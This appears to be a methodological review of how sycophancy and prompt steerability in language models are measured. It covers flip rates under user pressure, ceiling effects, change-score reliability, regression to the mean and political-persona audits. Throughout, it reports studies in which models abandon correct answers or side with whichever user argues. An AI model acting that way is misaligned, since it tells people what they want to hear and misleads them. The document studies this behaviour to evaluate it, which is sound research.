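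Counts like these can mislead, because a base model that gets few questions right in a given format has few right answers to lose. But for OLMo-2, the share of initially right answers that flipped also rose, from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

Differences in firmness can't explain all of the disagreement between studies here, though Yao and colleagues attribute part of it to them. If tuning makes models firmer, a flip rate that rises after tuning means the push must have grown by more than the firmness did. Yao and colleagues also tested four of the five base models, and in their tests the tuned versions flipped *less* when the claim came with the question.

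The prompts are probably the cause. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues pool several cues that resemble neither a user's opinion nor an expert's. One of them, the fake earlier answer, flipped about 99% of the tuned OLMo-2's correct answers. That cue is closer to the conversational tests, where tuned models also did worse. Running both sets of prompts on the four shared models, and recording firmness and push each time, would show whether the prompts are the whole cause.

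The studies also disagree about which stage of training matters. Yao and colleagues found that Tülu-3 gave up the most answers after supervised fine-tuning, and that preference optimisation then reduced this. In OLMo-2, capitulation grew at each stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B emerged at the preference stage, and that six related training methods produced at least as much of it. The effect of tuning seems to depend on the developer's training recipe and may not generalise across models.

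### Equally probable beliefs that move differently

Matching on firmness assumes that firmness captures everything relevant about the starting point. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested a similar assumption by comparing beliefs within a model. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rate "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

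One study used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. To measure the stability of a belief P, the study combined it with every other statement x that the model didn't reject, in the form "Given x, P". Stability is the share of those statements that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. In a typical model, a belief's own probability accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

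Dies and colleagues then matched beliefs that the probe rated as almost equally probable, with an average difference of at most 0.6 percentage points. They made three mild requests to reconsider each belief and recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer moved per round. They tested 12 tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on three subjects: city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%), the less stable beliefs moved more on average.

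That percentage makes the individual results look much more certain than they are. Only 11 of the 36 intervals lay entirely above zero, one lay entirely below it, and 24 included it. The median difference in movement was between 1 and 3 percentage points, depending on the subject. The share of positive results fell to 72.2% when stability was estimated differently, and the effects were closer to zero in base models.

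The comparison by Dies and colleagues also has a ceiling problem, because they matched beliefs on the probe's estimate and not on the probability that the model gave its own answer. A push that lowers the log-odds by 2 would reduce an answer at 99.9% by 0.6 percentage points and one at 98% by 11. If less stable beliefs started with slightly less probable answers, this compression near 100% could alone produce differences of the size they found. Their measure also counts movement in either direction, so a belief that gained support under challenge would count as having moved.

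This makes the study weak evidence that a belief's stability affects how far pressure moves it, though the idea is plausible and easy to test. An evaluator could compare more and less stable beliefs that start at the same log-odds for the model's answer, and measure how far the log-odds shift. If less stable beliefs still moved further, comparing models at equal firmness would not be enough to isolate susceptibility, because their beliefs could also differ in stability.

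### What to hold equal

De Marez and colleagues compare models on the same questions, but the tuned models are much firmer on them. Yao and colleagues compare models at the same firmness, but usually on different questions, so the base model may be tested on easy questions and the tuned model on hard ones. Pearl described this difficulty with babies of low birth weight. An evaluator can't fully avoid it, because two models that differ in firmness will rarely be equally firm on the same question.

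Each design's results therefore need support from the other's. Comparing firmness and push on the same questions works well if the push hardly depends on firmness, and Yao and colleagues found that it depends only modestly when the claim comes with the question. Both designs indicate that, in this setting, tuned models flip less because they are firmer, and neither showed that tuning made them harder to push.

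The two studies agree less about the effect of size. Yao and colleagues found that base models' leads stayed between 2 and 5 in log-odds from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and that a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than a tuned 8-billion-parameter one. De Marez and colleagues found larger gains with size, but they started from much smaller models, where most of the growth may occur. The results on push are harder to reconcile. De Marez and colleagues found that larger tuned models moved less, whereas Yao and colleagues found no decline with size and measured the largest pushes on tuned Qwen2.5 models at 32 and 72 billion parameters.

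The prompt format may explain some of the firmness. De Marez and colleagues gave each tuned model the question in that model's chat format. When Yao and colleagues tried both formats, switching from plain text to chat raised the firmness of Mistral's tuned model from 5–8 to 14–16. Three other tuned families changed by 1.4 or less. So part of the 10.75 could come from the format rather than from training, at least in some families.

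All of these studies also make the model choose between fixed options without reasoning first, and most of the models are small by current standards. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues report that in a pilot with written reasoning, the internal pattern that accompanied caving was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one they found without reasoning. So the figures for firmness and push may not apply to models that reason before answering.

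A company choosing between models still needs to know the total effect of pressure, measured on the questions and kinds of pressure its customers will bring. A developer trying to change susceptibility needs to know how far pressure pushes models that are equally firm, and also has reason to care where a model's protection comes from. De Marez and colleagues point out that training a model to be less overconfident could make it less firm, so that it flips more even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The developer couldn't detect that risk from the flip rate measured before the training.

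Whether a model's firmness is a strength depends on whether its answers are right. On the tests that Yao and colleagues used, released models typically gave their own answer a probability of 89% or more, although they got only 45% to 89% of the questions right. Firmness on wrong answers makes a model harder for users to correct. If training adds 4 to a model's firmness on right answers and nothing on wrong ones, the model keeps more of its right answers under pressure without becoming harder to correct. If training adds 4 to both, the flip rate on right answers falls by the same amount, but the model also becomes harder to correct. Measuring firmness separately on right and wrong answers would distinguish these cases.

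## How much of a difference in change is noise

Raw changes, flip rates and pushes all compare two measurements of the same model, and each measurement contains some noise. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common but leaves the noise from both. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether this makes change scores too noisy to rank people by. That debate is separate from the ones about baseline adjustment and the choice of scale.

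### The reliability of a difference

The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences and not noise. Suppose baseline scores and scores under pressure have equal variances, the same reliability r and independent errors, and that they correlate at c across models. Then:

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.9 and they correlate at 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. For example, if each set has a variance of 100, then 90 of that is real and 10 is noise. The real parts have a covariance of 80, so the real variance of the difference is 90 + 90 − 2 × 80 = 20. The noise in the two sets is uncorrelated, so the noise variance of the difference is 10 + 10 = 20.

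Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, found that the difference between two scores can be less reliable than the scores themselves. They gave students the same tests twice, three weeks apart. In one test, students reported which way an arrow pointed while the arrows around it pointed the same way or the opposite way. In the first group, reaction times in the two conditions had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. In a second group, the difference had a reliability of 0.57.

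### Can change scores rank anyone?

Frederic Lord worked out in the 1950s how to estimate a person's true change from two noisy scores. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, improved on this method and then advised against using change scores for most purposes. Their main complaint was that raw gains are "systematically related to any random error of measurement". A person who scores low at first through bad luck will seem to have gained more than they did.

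They also thought that most questions about change could be asked without change scores. A researcher can compare two randomly assigned treatments by their later scores, adjusted for baseline, and can find fast learners by picking the people who finish higher than their earlier results predict.

In 1983, Rogosa and Willett used algebra and a worked example to dispute the claim that difference scores are always unreliable, which Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* calls the "standard myth." *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, by Williams and Zimmerman, traces much of the pessimism to the simple formula's assumption that scores are equally spread out and equally reliable on both occasions. When the scores are equally reliable, equal spread makes the change least reliable. If scores vary much more on the second occasion, the change mostly reflects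 the second score. In one of their examples, the first scores have a tenth of the spread of the second, the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, and the change has a reliability of 0.89.

Among the five PARROT models in the trend-line comparison, pressure raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 11 points to 29. If the false expert changed about a tenth of a model's answers, the random choice of 1,302 questions would add only about 1 point of noise to the model's raw change in accuracy. The reliability of the five changes would then exceed 0.99. But GPT-4, which fell by 53.7 points, accounts for nearly all of the variance in those changes. Among the other four models, reliability would be about 0.9, and with 200 questions it would be below 0.6. The reliability of a ranking therefore depends on which models are in it, and ranking similar models requires a much larger test.

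Both sides accept the algebra, so the reliability of change scores has to be measured for each test. Williams and Zimmerman claim only that subtracting one score from another doesn't by itself make the result unreliable, not that change scores are usually reliable. Hedge and colleagues' results support this, since the reliabilities of their differences ranged from 0 to 0.82. The highest was for errors in a task where people rarely erred in the easy condition, so subtracting the baseline added little noise (without one extreme participant, it was 0.74). Similarly, if every model in a comparison starts near 100%, its raw change is nearly as reliable as its score under pressure.

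Evaluators can measure reliability directly by splitting the questions into random halves and checking whether the models' changes fall in a similar order on both. The defenders of change scores seem right that nobody should reject them in advance. But Cronbach and Furby's complaint about luck at baseline still applies, because even a fairly reliable change score can mislead anyone who relates it to the starting score.

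### Strong effects and poor rankings

A test can show clearly that pressure lowers accuracy and still rank models badly. Psychologists know this problem from the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a printed word such as "red". Almost everyone slows down when the word and the ink colour conflict, and Hedge and colleagues cite a project in which every laboratory that tried to reproduce the effect succeeded. But in their own data, the size of each person's slowdown had a reliability of only 0.60 to 0.66.

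Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that an average effect is easiest to detect when people react alike, whereas ranking people requires them to react differently. Krajcsi also distinguishes the amount of noise from its size relative to real differences. Noise of 30 milliseconds is serious if people differ by 5 milliseconds but minor if they differ by 200.

A ceiling lowers reliability because it shrinks the real differences more than the noise. Suppose an objection pushes half the models by 1.5 and the other half by 2.5. Each model answers 200 questions once in each condition, with the same firmness on every question.

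| | Firmness 2 | Firmness 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Score under pressure | 62.2% or 37.8% | 98.9% or 97.1% |
| Real spread of the changes (standard deviation) | 12.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Noise in each change (standard deviation) | 4.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The models differ equally in susceptibility in both columns. Near the ceiling, the real spread is smaller by a factor of 13, but the noise is smaller by a factor of only 4. Restoring the reliability to 0.90 would take about 2,400 questions. Fewer would be needed if the questions were harder or the objection stronger, because either change would move the scores back towards the middle of the scale. Psychologists have had some success with a similar approach. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that redesigned versions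 of these tasks gave reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials.

Unreliable scores also make tests look less correlated than they are. An observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In Hedge and colleagues' data, correcting for unreliability raised the correlation between two measures of self-control from 0.52 to 0.90.

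Noise of this kind probably doesn't explain why Huang and Zhang found no agreement between models' rankings under stated opinions and under bare disputes. The rankings agreed closely within each kind of pushback, which would be very unlikely if either set of scores were mostly noise. The correlation between the two kinds is also so close to zero that correcting it for noise leaves it almost zero.

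### Regression to the mean

Luck in the baseline scores can also look like a real difference between models. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and an objection lowers every one of them to 70%. With 100 questions, the baseline scores have a standard deviation of 4 points from luck alone, so the best of the ten will typically score about 86% and the worst about 74%. That luck doesn't carry over to the second run, where both will score about 70% on average. The top scorer therefore seems to lose 16 points and the bottom scorer only 4, and an evaluator could easily conclude that stronger models are more fragile.

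*Regression to the mean* happens whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives the example of height. If parents' and children's heights correlate at 0.5, parents one standard deviation above average have children who are, on average, only half a standard deviation above average.

The baseline appears twice when we correlate it with change, once by itself and once, with a minus sign, inside the change. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* calls this *mathematical coupling*. If the two scores have equal variances and correlate at c, then:

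correlation between baseline and change = −√((1 − c)/2)

If two scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the first score and the change from first to second is −0.32. If the two scores are unrelated, it is −0.71, so a strong negative correlation can appear even if the second score is pure chance.

In 1962, the medical statistician P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change with the *average* of the two scores instead. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, which deals with the same problem in patients' recovery, notes that this correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have equal variances. If the noise is about equally large on both occasions, it doesn't create a false correlation.

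But Oldham's correlation does not correct for a ceiling. Models A and B from the opening example received the same push, but the gap between them grew from 25 points to 61 as they moved away from the top of the scale. When pressure spreads scores out like this, Oldham's correlation will indicate that weaker models changed more, even if all the models are equally susceptible. With language models, an evaluator can deal with the noise more simply by running the baseline twice, using the first run to sort the models and the second to calculate their changes. Luck in the first run then has no effect on the changes.

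Regression to the mean also affects worst-case scores, such as those of De Marez and colleagues, who scored each model on the most damaging of 13 manipulations. If all 13 had a true flip rate of 20% and each was tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the highest observed rate would average about 27%. Retesting the most damaging manipulation on new questions would remove this inflation.

### Answers that change without pressure

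Many sycophancy tests ask each question once, keep the questions the model got right, and then apply pressure. Some of those answers were right by luck. Suppose model J has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 60% of the questions and a 50% chance on the other 40%. The filter keeps 77% of the questions. If the evaluator asks these again in new conversations without pressure, 16.7% of the answers will be wrong.

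Model K is right 99% of the time on 60% of the questions and 1% of the time on the rest. Only 1.7% of its kept answers will be wrong on the second attempt. A test without a control would show a 15-point difference between J and K even if no one objected to their answers.

If p is the chance of a right answer on each question, the general formula for independent answers is:

spontaneous flip rate = average of p(1 − p) / average of p

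When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of the kept answers flip. This flip rate is usually lower when the earlier answer is still in the conversation, so a two-turn test needs a two-turn control, such as Huang and Zhang's replays.

A stricter filter helps only partly. If the evaluator keeps only the questions J answers correctly five times out of five, J's spontaneous flip rate falls to about 6%. But only 48% of the questions remain, and J answers nearly all of them firmly, so the test gives less information about the answers that pressure is most likely to change.

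The problem is worse for questions about values, on which a model may be evenly split. Two independent answers to such a question differ half the time, and pressure may not change the flip rate at all. Suppose a user always argues for the same side, and this raises that side's share of the answers from 50% to 80%. The answer under pressure then differs from the baseline answer 80% of the time when the baseline opposed the user and 20% of the time when it agreed. The flip rate averages 50%, the same as without pressure. An evaluator could detect the 30-point shift by comparing the share of answers on the user's side with and without pressure.

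### What more samples can and can't fix

People remember their earlier answers, so psychologists can rarely ask the same question many times and treat the replies as independent. With a language model it only takes a new conversation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this helps by dividing the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

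Asking each question K times divides the variance within questions by K and leaves the variance between questions unchanged. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. Two answers per question then reduce the total by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, and reducing the rest requires new questions.

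Giving two models the same questions also reduces the noise, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Miller calculates the smallest true difference in accuracy that a test of 198 questions would detect 80% of the time. That difference is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Unlimited answers per question would lower it only to about 6.6.

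A difference in *change* is harder to detect because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the variance between questions is the same as in Miller's example, the smallest detectable difference is 17.6 points with one answer per question in each condition and 8.4 points with ten. Many published differences between models are smaller than that.

Miller's figures come from assumed distributions, but *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise on real tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions, sampling their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question reduced the noise considerably. On a coding test with 164 questions, a difference between two typical models had to reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis used one answer per question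 from each model and didn't pair the answers by question. Pairing them lowered this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers lowered it to between 2 and 4.

Wang measured ordinary scores, not reactions to pressure, and the gain may be smaller for reactions. Huang and Zhang found that different models are undecided on largely different stories. If pressure moves different models on different questions, the choice of questions adds more noise, and collecting more answers to the same questions can't reduce that part of it.

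Setting the temperature to zero and rewording the same questions don't reduce noise as much as they seem to. A temperature of zero removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, but in one of Miller's examples it also triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every question becomes either always right or always wrong. Reworded questions add less information than their number suggests because answers to related prompts tend to be correlated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that ignoring this correlation made the standard error three times too small. Sycophancy tests that try 21 phrasings of the same claim have a similar structure.

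A researcher testing whether larger models change less has only one data point per model, so collecting more answers from each model can't make up for having too few models. With ten models, the correlation between size and change has to be at least 0.63 in either direction to reach significance, however precisely each change is measured.

### When almost nothing fails

If a model gives in so rarely that a test records no failures, the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn against using this formula for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which doesn't shrink to zero width at 0% or 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

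If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. No failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian formula gives almost the same limit for 100 trials, 2.9%.

Differences between two low rates are even harder to establish. If two models answer the same questions once each and one never fails, the other must fail at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, no matter how many questions there are. With five failures, the chance that equally good models would produce such a one-sided result is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3%. With six, it is 3.1%.

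On PARROT, GPT-5 switched to the false expert's option on 0.6% of the questions it had first answered correctly, or about 7 out of 1,200 (Wilson interval 0.3% to 1.2%). If another model switched on 12 of the same questions, its rate would be 1.0%, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The published rate also can't rule out that all of GPT-5's switches were spontaneous.

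Suppose a developer reports that a new version has cut the rate of giving in from 0.3% to 0.1%. A test would need about 7,800 independent questions per version to detect this difference 80% of the time. Asking 100 questions 78 times each would produce as many answers but much less evidence if a few questions cause most of the failures, because the rates would then depend largely on whether the test happened to include those questions.

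## Steering and stated values: scales with two ends

In accuracy tests, evaluators mostly push a model in one direction, away from the right answer. Personality traits and political positions have no right answer, so evaluators try to steer models both ways, for example towards more agreeableness and towards less. How far a model can move each way depends on its baseline, and the two distances are equal only when the baseline is in the middle of the scale.

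Compression makes the two directions look even more different. Suppose a steering prompt moves a model's preference by 2 in log-odds, whichever direction the evaluator chooses.

| Baseline | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% (+38.1) | 11.9% (−38.1) |
| 75% | 95.7% (+20.7) | 28.9% (−46.1) |
| 90% | 98.5% (+8.5) | 54.9% (−35.1) |
| 98% | 99.7% (+1.7) | 86.9% (−11.1) |

All four models are equally steerable in both directions. But the model with a 90% baseline moves down four times as far as it moves up, so an evaluator could easily and mistakenly conclude that it resists becoming more agreeable.

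### IBM's steerability index

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM (2024) built one of the first benchmarks for this kind of steering. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, they tested six small open models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits, including agreeableness, risk-seeking and political conservatism. Each trait has short statements for and against it, such as "It is important to be kind" and "I am cold and aloof".

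In the benchmark, the evaluator first asks the model whether it would say each statement and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". An answer counts as positive if the model accepts a statement for the trait or rejects one against it. The answers give a *base profile*, a probability distribution for how often the model answers positively. The evaluator then adds one or more statements to the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation), under the heading "You abide by the following principles", and asks about other statements on the same trait to get a steered profile.

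Miehling and colleagues compare profiles by the *Wasserstein distance* between them. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. When one profile simply lies higher than the other, the distance equals the difference between their averages.

Let W be this distance, and let "top" and "bottom" be the profiles of a model that gives only positive or only negative answers. Then:

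upward index = [W(base, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(bottom, top)

The downward index has the same form, with distances to the bottom in the numerator. Miehling and colleagues call W(base, top) the model's upward *steering capacity*, which is its headroom. Because a distance can't be negative, the second term in the numerator is at best zero, so:

upward index ≤ W(base, top) / W(bottom, top)

The index can't exceed the steering capacity divided by the full range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with a baseline of 0.95 can score at most 0.05 when steered upward, even if it follows the steering prompt perfectly. A model that moves from 0.50 to 0.60 scores 0.10, twice that maximum, after using only a fifth of its steering capacity.

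When the steered profile lies between the base profile and the top, the distances are differences between averages, and the index reduces to:

upward index = (steered average − base average) / (top average − bottom average)

This is raw change on a fixed range. Dividing the change by the steering capacity would give a normalised gain, which has its own problems near a ceiling.

Miehling and colleagues say the index accounts for each model's baseline, "allowing for a uniform comparison" across models and traits. They distinguish a skewed baseline from real resistance to steering, but the formula only subtracts the baseline, so the index still mixes the two.

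### Are models easier to steer downward?

With one steering statement in the prompt, the models' average indices ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 for upward steering and from 0.15 to 0.56 for downward steering. Miehling and colleagues concluded that models tend to be more steerable in the negative direction.

Another possible explanation is the models' baselines. Averaged over the 32 traits, every model's baseline is between 0.68 and 0.75, so scores have two to three times as much room to fall as to rise. If steering moved scores through the same fraction of the available room in each direction, the indices for the two directions would differ by the same factor. The table compares the ratio of the room with the ratio of the indices for four of the models.

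| Model | Average baseline | Room down ÷ room up | Downward index ÷ upward index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Granite 13B | 0.72 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Granite 7B | 0.68 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Headroom could explain all of the asymmetry in Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. Only Granite 7B moved down more than its headroom would predict, while Granite 13B moved down less.

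This comparison is rough because the baselines average all 32 traits, while the average indices give equal weight to four groups of traits. The political group allows a closer check, assuming it consists of the two plainly political traits, liberal and conservative. Llama 3.1 8B had an average baseline of 0.76 on these traits and indices of 0.16 upward and 0.51 downward, each about two thirds of the available room. Llama 3 8B looks more steerable downward on the raw indices, but it looks more steerable upward when they are divided by the available room, because it used about 80% of its room upward and 64% downward.

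Steering can use up the same share of headroom in both directions without pushing equally hard, so these figures can't show that the models are equally steerable both ways. The benchmark already computes the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for every question but records only which is larger. Recording the difference between them, with and without steering, could settle this by showing how hard steering pushes on each statement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures activation steering this way and reports the share of samples that move in the wrong direction, which an average can hide.

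Traits with baselines near the middle, such as extraversion in Phi-3-medium (0.505), would be the most informative. If the downward push is still larger there, the asymmetry is real. These baselines still need checking, because a model that answers "yes" to everything also scores about 0.5.

### When every model starts from the same text

Evaluators can choose the text a model rewrites, but they can't choose its baseline personality. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested steerability by having every model rewrite the same texts, so that all the models had the same starting points. They scored news articles, novels, social media posts and television synopses on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1. They weighted the texts to cover these scales evenly. The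 main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each, such as making a text slightly more formal and much shorter.

The score is the distance between the rewritten text and the target, so moving the text further doesn't always improve it. Chang and colleagues also split the error into two parts. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. If a text has a formality of 0.4, the target is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.6, miscalibration is 0.5. *Orthogonality*, which measures side effects, is the movement in unrequested directions divided by the total movement.

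Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects decreased much less with model size. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of the models tested, but it was still 0.718. Its median distance from the target was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random.

The baseline problem doesn't explain the difference in miscalibration between the small and large Llama models, because both models rewrote the same texts towards the same targets. Dividing by the requested change is also safer here than dividing by headroom, since the evaluator sets the requested change and a model's behaviour can't reduce it.

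Ceilings can still affect individual scores. Chang and colleagues set each scale to cover the middle 95% of the original texts and clipped values outside that range. A model that greatly overshoots a target near the end of a scale may therefore seem to have stopped close to the target.

### Political personas

It is harder to give models a common starting point on political tests, and most models start left of centre. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of 12 political personas to adopt. The personas covered four directions at three intensities. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each persona and ten times without one.

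Bućan and colleagues distinguish *displacement*, the distance from the baseline, from *proximity*, the distance left to the target. Suppose a scale runs from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left) and a model starts at 70. A left-wing persona moves it 25 points to 95, which is 5 points from the left end. A right-wing persona moves it 55 points to 15, which is 15 points from the right end. The model looks easier to steer right if we measure displacement, but easier to steer left if we measure proximity.

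They argue that this explains why earlier audits disagreed about which direction is easier, and that the effect is "geometric, not differential compliance". The first claim is convincing, but the second goes too far, because a conflict between two measures doesn't show that models comply equally in both directions.

The reported figures are compatible with real differences between models. The choice of persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic positions, and the choice of model only 2.5%. But the interaction between persona and model explained another 8.4%, so the models differed more in how they responded to particular personas than in their average position. Differences in susceptibility would appear in that interaction, but so would the effects of unequal baselines and of answers that had reached the end of the scale.

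*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models followed the "Left" half of an Authoritarian-Left persona more reliably than the "Authoritarian" half. If these models already lean left and libertarian, they can match "Left" by staying roughly where they are but must cross the scale to match "Authoritarian", so how closely they match each half doesn't show how far they moved.

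### A conservative user and a progressive one

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, report a much larger asymmetry. They changed only who was asking, with an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." On 500 questions that divide American voters, six leading models gave answers closer to Democrats' answers 70–77% of the time at baseline. That share rose to 85–93% with a progressive user and fell to 14–43% with a conservative one.

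How asymmetric this looks depends on the scale. The first row below uses Törnberg and Schimmel's average shifts in Wasserstein distance, and the other two use the midpoint of each percentage range.

| Measure | Progressive user | Conservative user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.010 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
| Share of answers closer to Democrats | 15.5 points | 45 points | 2.9 |
| The same share in log-odds | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.8 |

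Most of the asymmetry disappears in log-odds. The remaining factor of 1.8 is approximate, because the log-odds of an average share don't give the average push. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the asymmetry isn't an artifact of the scale, since it appears in both of their measures, but both are bounded.

The two openings may also differ in strength. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time for an unidentified user, 87% for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. The progressive opening therefore shifted the expected answer by 12 points, compared with 56 for the conservative one. If the models already assume that an unidentified user leans left, the baseline includes some pressure, and a progressive user adds little to it.

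Models that leaned further left at baseline moved further right for the conservative user (correlation 0.80) and less far left for the progressive one (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as evidence that the models accommodate the user rather than resist conservative cues. They acknowledge that a ceiling effect would produce the same correlations. Random error in the baseline scores would too, because each shift is measured from the baseline. With six models, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the data are too weak to distinguish these explanations.

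### Moving the wrong way

Headroom can't explain a model that moves away from the position it was told to adopt. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test while playing 200,000 invented people. They then added "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian" to each person's description and measured the shift on an economic and a social axis.

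Much of the result fits the explanation that answers had more room to move in one direction than the other. Before any label was added, they were concentrated in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. On the social axis, Qwen2.5-72B then moved 6.88 units towards authoritarianism under one label, but only 2.35 towards libertarianism under the other.

On the economic axis, however, three of the four smallest models moved *right* when told to be left-leaning libertarians. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 units to the right, further than it did under the right-authoritarian label (1.59). If these models had already been at the left end of the scale, their scores would have stayed the same, so the shift must have another cause. Perhaps the models associate "libertarian" with free markets.

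The same group (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues) had tested these four small models in an earlier paper, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024). They used the slightly different label "left libertarian" and suggested that shifts under it were generally smaller because the models already leaned that way. Every model's economic shift had the opposite sign from its shift in the later study (negative numbers are shifts to the left).

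| Model | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |

Changing the prompt or procedure can apparently turn a shift to the left into a shift to the right, which no change of scale can do. A ranking of these models by how readily they move left therefore wouldn't hold from one study to the next. Sampling error is tiny with so many simulated people, but it doesn't measure this variation between studies.

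Rewording the instructions can also move a model as much as deliberate steering does. In the later study, paraphrasing moved Mistral's average social position by 1.51 units, while the left-libertarian label moved it by 1.25. For Llama 3.1 70B, the label had a much larger effect than the paraphrases (1.90 vs. 0.54).

### Assistants with and without an opinion

Stated opinions raise the same problem in conversation, because an assistant may start out agreeing with the user, disagreeing or somewhere in between. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including the death penalty and vaccine safety. Another AI model played the user for five turns, either asking for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence or arguing for a position without asking for the assistant's.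 A third model judged whether the assistant's final reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused to engage.

An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with both a user who supported the claim and one who opposed it. The median rate was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. When users argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 was sycophantic on 8% of topics, Kimi K2 on 24% and Llama 4 Maverick on 95%.

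These rates don't show where each assistant started. Nogueira and colleagues therefore used conversations with an undecided user as a baseline, and separated cases where the assistant had stayed neutral from cases where it had taken a side. In the second group, the new user always argued against the assistant's position. The table shows how often each of three models, playing the user, persuaded the assistants.

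| Model playing the user | Assistant initially neutral | Assistant initially opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77.3% | 58.6% |

The lower rates in the right column don't show that opinionated assistants are less susceptible. An opposed assistant has to give up one position and adopt the other, which is a larger shift than a neutral assistant makes by taking a side. The two columns also contain different mixtures of assistants and topics.

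Nogueira and colleagues also conclude that the quality of the user's arguments matters mainly when the assistant starts out opposed. The gap between the most and least persuasive users was 12.4 percentage points for opposed assistants and 6.3 for neutral ones. But the rates for neutral assistants are closer to the ceiling, and in log-odds the gaps are proportionally closer, at 0.55 and 0.40. Even in percentage points, the difference between the gaps is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points if the conversations are independent.

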